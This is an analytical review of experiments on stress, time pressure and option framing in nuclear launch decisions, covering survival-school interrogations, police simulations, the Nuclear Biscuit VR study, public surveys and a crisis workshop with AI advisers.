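Military survival schools put troops through frightening training to help them withstand capture and interrogation, so researchers can measure intense stress there without having to create it. *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger* reports that trainees' heart rates peaked at an average of 173.5 beats a minute during a mock interrogation. Their cortisol rose to five times its level in an ordinary week of classes, compared with two or three times in the Trier Social Stress Test. However, harm to thinking does not necessarily increase in proportion to cortisol.

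A stronger hormonal response can accompany better performance. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* describes a 2001 study by Charles Morgan and colleagues of 44 soldiers at a survival school. Soldiers whose cortisol rose more under interrogation tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.45). However, instructors gave the scores partly by judging how interesting the soldier's behaviour would be to an interrogator, so they are a poor measure of whether the soldier could weigh conflicting evidence.

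In a larger study in 2004, Morgan's team tested whether trainees could later pick their interrogator out of a live line-up. Trainees chose correctly 62% of the time after a mild interrogation, but only 30% of the time after a physically threatening one. The difference is roughly 0.8 standard deviations, again well above the usual laboratory effects, though this study tested memory for faces rather than working memory.

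Survival training also combines fear with hunger and lost sleep. In *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?*, Wisén, Larsson and colleagues (2022) tested Swedish soldiers' thinking before the training and again after it ended, about 24 hours later. One group of 20 began the training after 48 hours of intense tasks. These results apply better to a leader worn down by a long crisis than to an officer in the first minutes of an alarm.

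Police experiments come closer to those first minutes because they can include a small but real threat of pain. The Dutch officers whose aim got worse faced an opponent firing soap cartridges at them. In 2012 the same researchers and a colleague asked 36 officers to shoot at armed suspects on a screen and hold fire when a suspect surrendered. The officers shot surrendering suspects more often when a cannon could fire small plastic bullets back at them. Their eye movements hardly changed, so the researchers thought the officers were acting on what they expected to see.

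A police officer who mistakes an unarmed person for a gunman makes the same kind of error as a warning officer who confirms a false missile alarm. But the police officer has only an instant to respond, while the warning officer can usually wait for data from another sensor.

### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation of a president's launch decision, named after the card that carries the president's codes. They carried out one experiment and two controlled observations. Their participants in late 2021 were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

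In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021), a journalist, describes taking part in a virtual simulation of a nuclear alert. A siren sounded in the Oval Office and a military officer led him to an underground room. The noise made the briefing hard to follow, and it took him a few minutes to remember that he could have the siren switched off. Sensors had detected 299 missiles coming from Russia, and a clock showed that he had 12 minutes and 44 seconds. He had three written options, which would kill 5 to 15 million, 10 to 25 million or 30 to 45 million people. He rejected all three and ordered a strike only if warheads landed and the attack proved real.

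Kütt told Borger that very few participants had decided not to respond. Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision* reports that two-thirds launched, even when warned of a possible false alarm. Weiner thought some people picked an option "just because they want to be over". Janis and Mann would probably call this hypervigilance.

The simulation does not show that stress caused these choices. All three written options were strikes, a general warned that the country would lose its land-based missiles if Borger did not decide in time, and an aide asked him how he could face the country if he failed to respond. A relaxed person might have made the same choices under that pressure. The designers wrote the pressure into the script, though it may be realistic because they interviewed former officials. One of their main funders was Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons.

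The public summaries also omit the number of participants. If there were 30, for example, a result of two-thirds would be compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 81%. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) have deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews, which other researchers could use to check how participants reached their decisions.

Virtual danger can affect people who know it is not real. In Slater's version of the Milgram experiment, volunteers gave shocks to a computer-generated woman. *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience* reports that six of the 23 who could see and hear her stopped early, while all 11 who communicated with her by text continued to the end. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. Quitting early also suggests discomfort at hurting someone rather than fear for one's own life.

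### Does it help to list "do not launch"?

In a survey experiment, Weiner also found that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as an option than when they saw only strikes. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that the extra refusals came from people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that these people had wanted to refuse but lacked the presence of mind to say so.

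The participants may have assumed they had to choose one of the survey's answers, whereas a president can refuse out loud. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente describe the same pattern in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, but the manuscript reporting the experiment is still unpublished, and neither account gives percentages. Slovic and his colleagues want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strikes, in the same format. This might influence presidents less than survey participants, but it would take almost no effort.

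NTI's *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions*, an article based partly on an interview with Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, discusses a different study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026). That study surveyed 2,957 American adults online about the fictional war with Iran. Versions of the scenario gave different numbers of American troops who would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, or gave no number. Half of the participants first saw only the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half saw only the one that would kill two million. Everyone later chose again with both strikes available.

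| Strike seen first | Chose a nuclear strike at first | Chose either strike when both were available |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Two million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

By the second choice, both groups had the same options. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so the gap of about eight percentage points must come from which option each group saw first. People who began with the deadlier strike apparently found the smaller one more acceptable by comparison. In the group that began with the smaller strike, support for it fell slightly, from 31.6% to 28.2%, when the researchers added the deadlier one, so seeing the two together did not by itself produce this effect.

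NTI's article says the smaller strike was the most common choice in every version, but about 70% of all choices were to continue the ground war. Participants had no deadline and no reason to be afraid, and they were deciding whether to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The study is good evidence that the order of options influences calm members of the public, but it does not show how much the order would influence a president who believed missiles were on their way.

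Factors other than military facts can influence officials too. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and American and British government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. Polls would hardly matter in a ten-minute alert, but the experiment shows that researchers can recruit participants who are much closer to power than students are.

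### An AI adviser in the room

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which groups, rather than individuals, worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, invited analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group played the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added deepfakes, cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation, and the third also included AI warnings about points where bias might arise.

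Participants thought that people would trust an AI when it agreed with them and dismiss it when it did not. This fits the experiments in which hurried people stayed close to their first answer. Participants also noticed that authority in their groups tended to shift to whoever spoke with confidence, so a team may guard against a bad decision less well than its size suggests.

These are hypotheses, because Pogrebna and Paul give no figures for how often groups followed the AI, and much of the discussion was about how real leaders might behave. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement in the third round. A stronger design would randomise the order and include both correct and incorrect AI assessments, as the West Point experiment did.

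### Can anyone measure a breaking point?

*Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a preprint, tries to express the danger mathematically. In its model, stress, bias and sensitivity to losses increase errors of perception and reasoning, while decision time reduces them. Deterrence holds only as long as the total distortion stays below a critical threshold. A simple illustration of the idea, which is not the preprint's own equation, would be

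*D* = (*S* + *B* + *L*) / *T*,

where *D* is distortion, *S* stress, *B* bias, *L* sensitivity to losses and *T* minutes available. If *S* is 6 and *B* and *L* are both 2, then *D* is 1 with ten minutes to decide and 2.5 with four. With a threshold of 2, deterrence would fail in the shorter case. With a threshold of 3 it would hold in both.

| Term | Could researchers measure it? |
|---|---|
| Decision time | Yes, in a simulator, and roughly in an alert |
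| Stress | Partly, but hormones, ratings and behaviour can disagree |
| Bias | One bias at a time; different biases can cancel out |
| Sensitivity to losses | Yes for small sums of money, but not for cities |
| Threshold | Not from history, because nuclear deterrence has never visibly failed |

Berkun's artillery experiment illustrates the difficulty of measuring stress, since a third of the soldiers fled although their stress ratings were barely higher than the control groups'. The threshold is a bigger problem because someone could set it just above the distortion in every past crisis and the model would fit them all, much as the inverted-U curve can fit any result.

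More time may not always reduce distortion either, because stress harms working memory more as time passes. And a distorted judgement could lead a president to dismiss a real attack as easily as to launch on a false alarm. Researchers could test part of the idea by varying stress and deadlines separately in a warning simulator. They could then see whether the two together cause more errors than their separate effects would predict, as they seemed to in the weight-limit experiment.

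### Which findings carry over?

A finding is safer to apply if it has held across different people and tasks, and if the claim concerns the direction of an effect rather than its size. The table starts with the findings that are safest to apply.

| Kind of finding | How safely it carries over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How base rates and independent sensors change the chance that an alarm is real | Very safely | This is arithmetic, though the inputs are uncertain |
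| People with a short deadline examine less evidence | Safely | It appears in several kinds of task |
| Experts recognise situations they have practised | Safely for identifying launches, poorly for judging an enemy's intentions | Nobody has practised with a real nuclear attack |
| Stress makes it harder to combine information | Fairly safely for direction, not for size | Stronger fear may do more harm, but training may reduce it |
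| Hurried people stay close to the first answer they have | Fairly safely for direction, not for size | Both students and specialists have shown it, but without fear |
| The list of options influences choices | Uncertainly | The participants were mostly calm members of the public |
| Fear or anger changes how much risk people take | Poorly | Results conflict, and a president has no safe option |
| The share of people who would launch | Very poorly | It depends on the script, the options and who takes part |

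Researchers could improve the evidence about warning officers fairly quickly by testing serving crews in their own simulators with realistic false alarms. Presidents are harder to study because, even if every living current and former president took part, the sample would be too small to detect anything but a very large effect.
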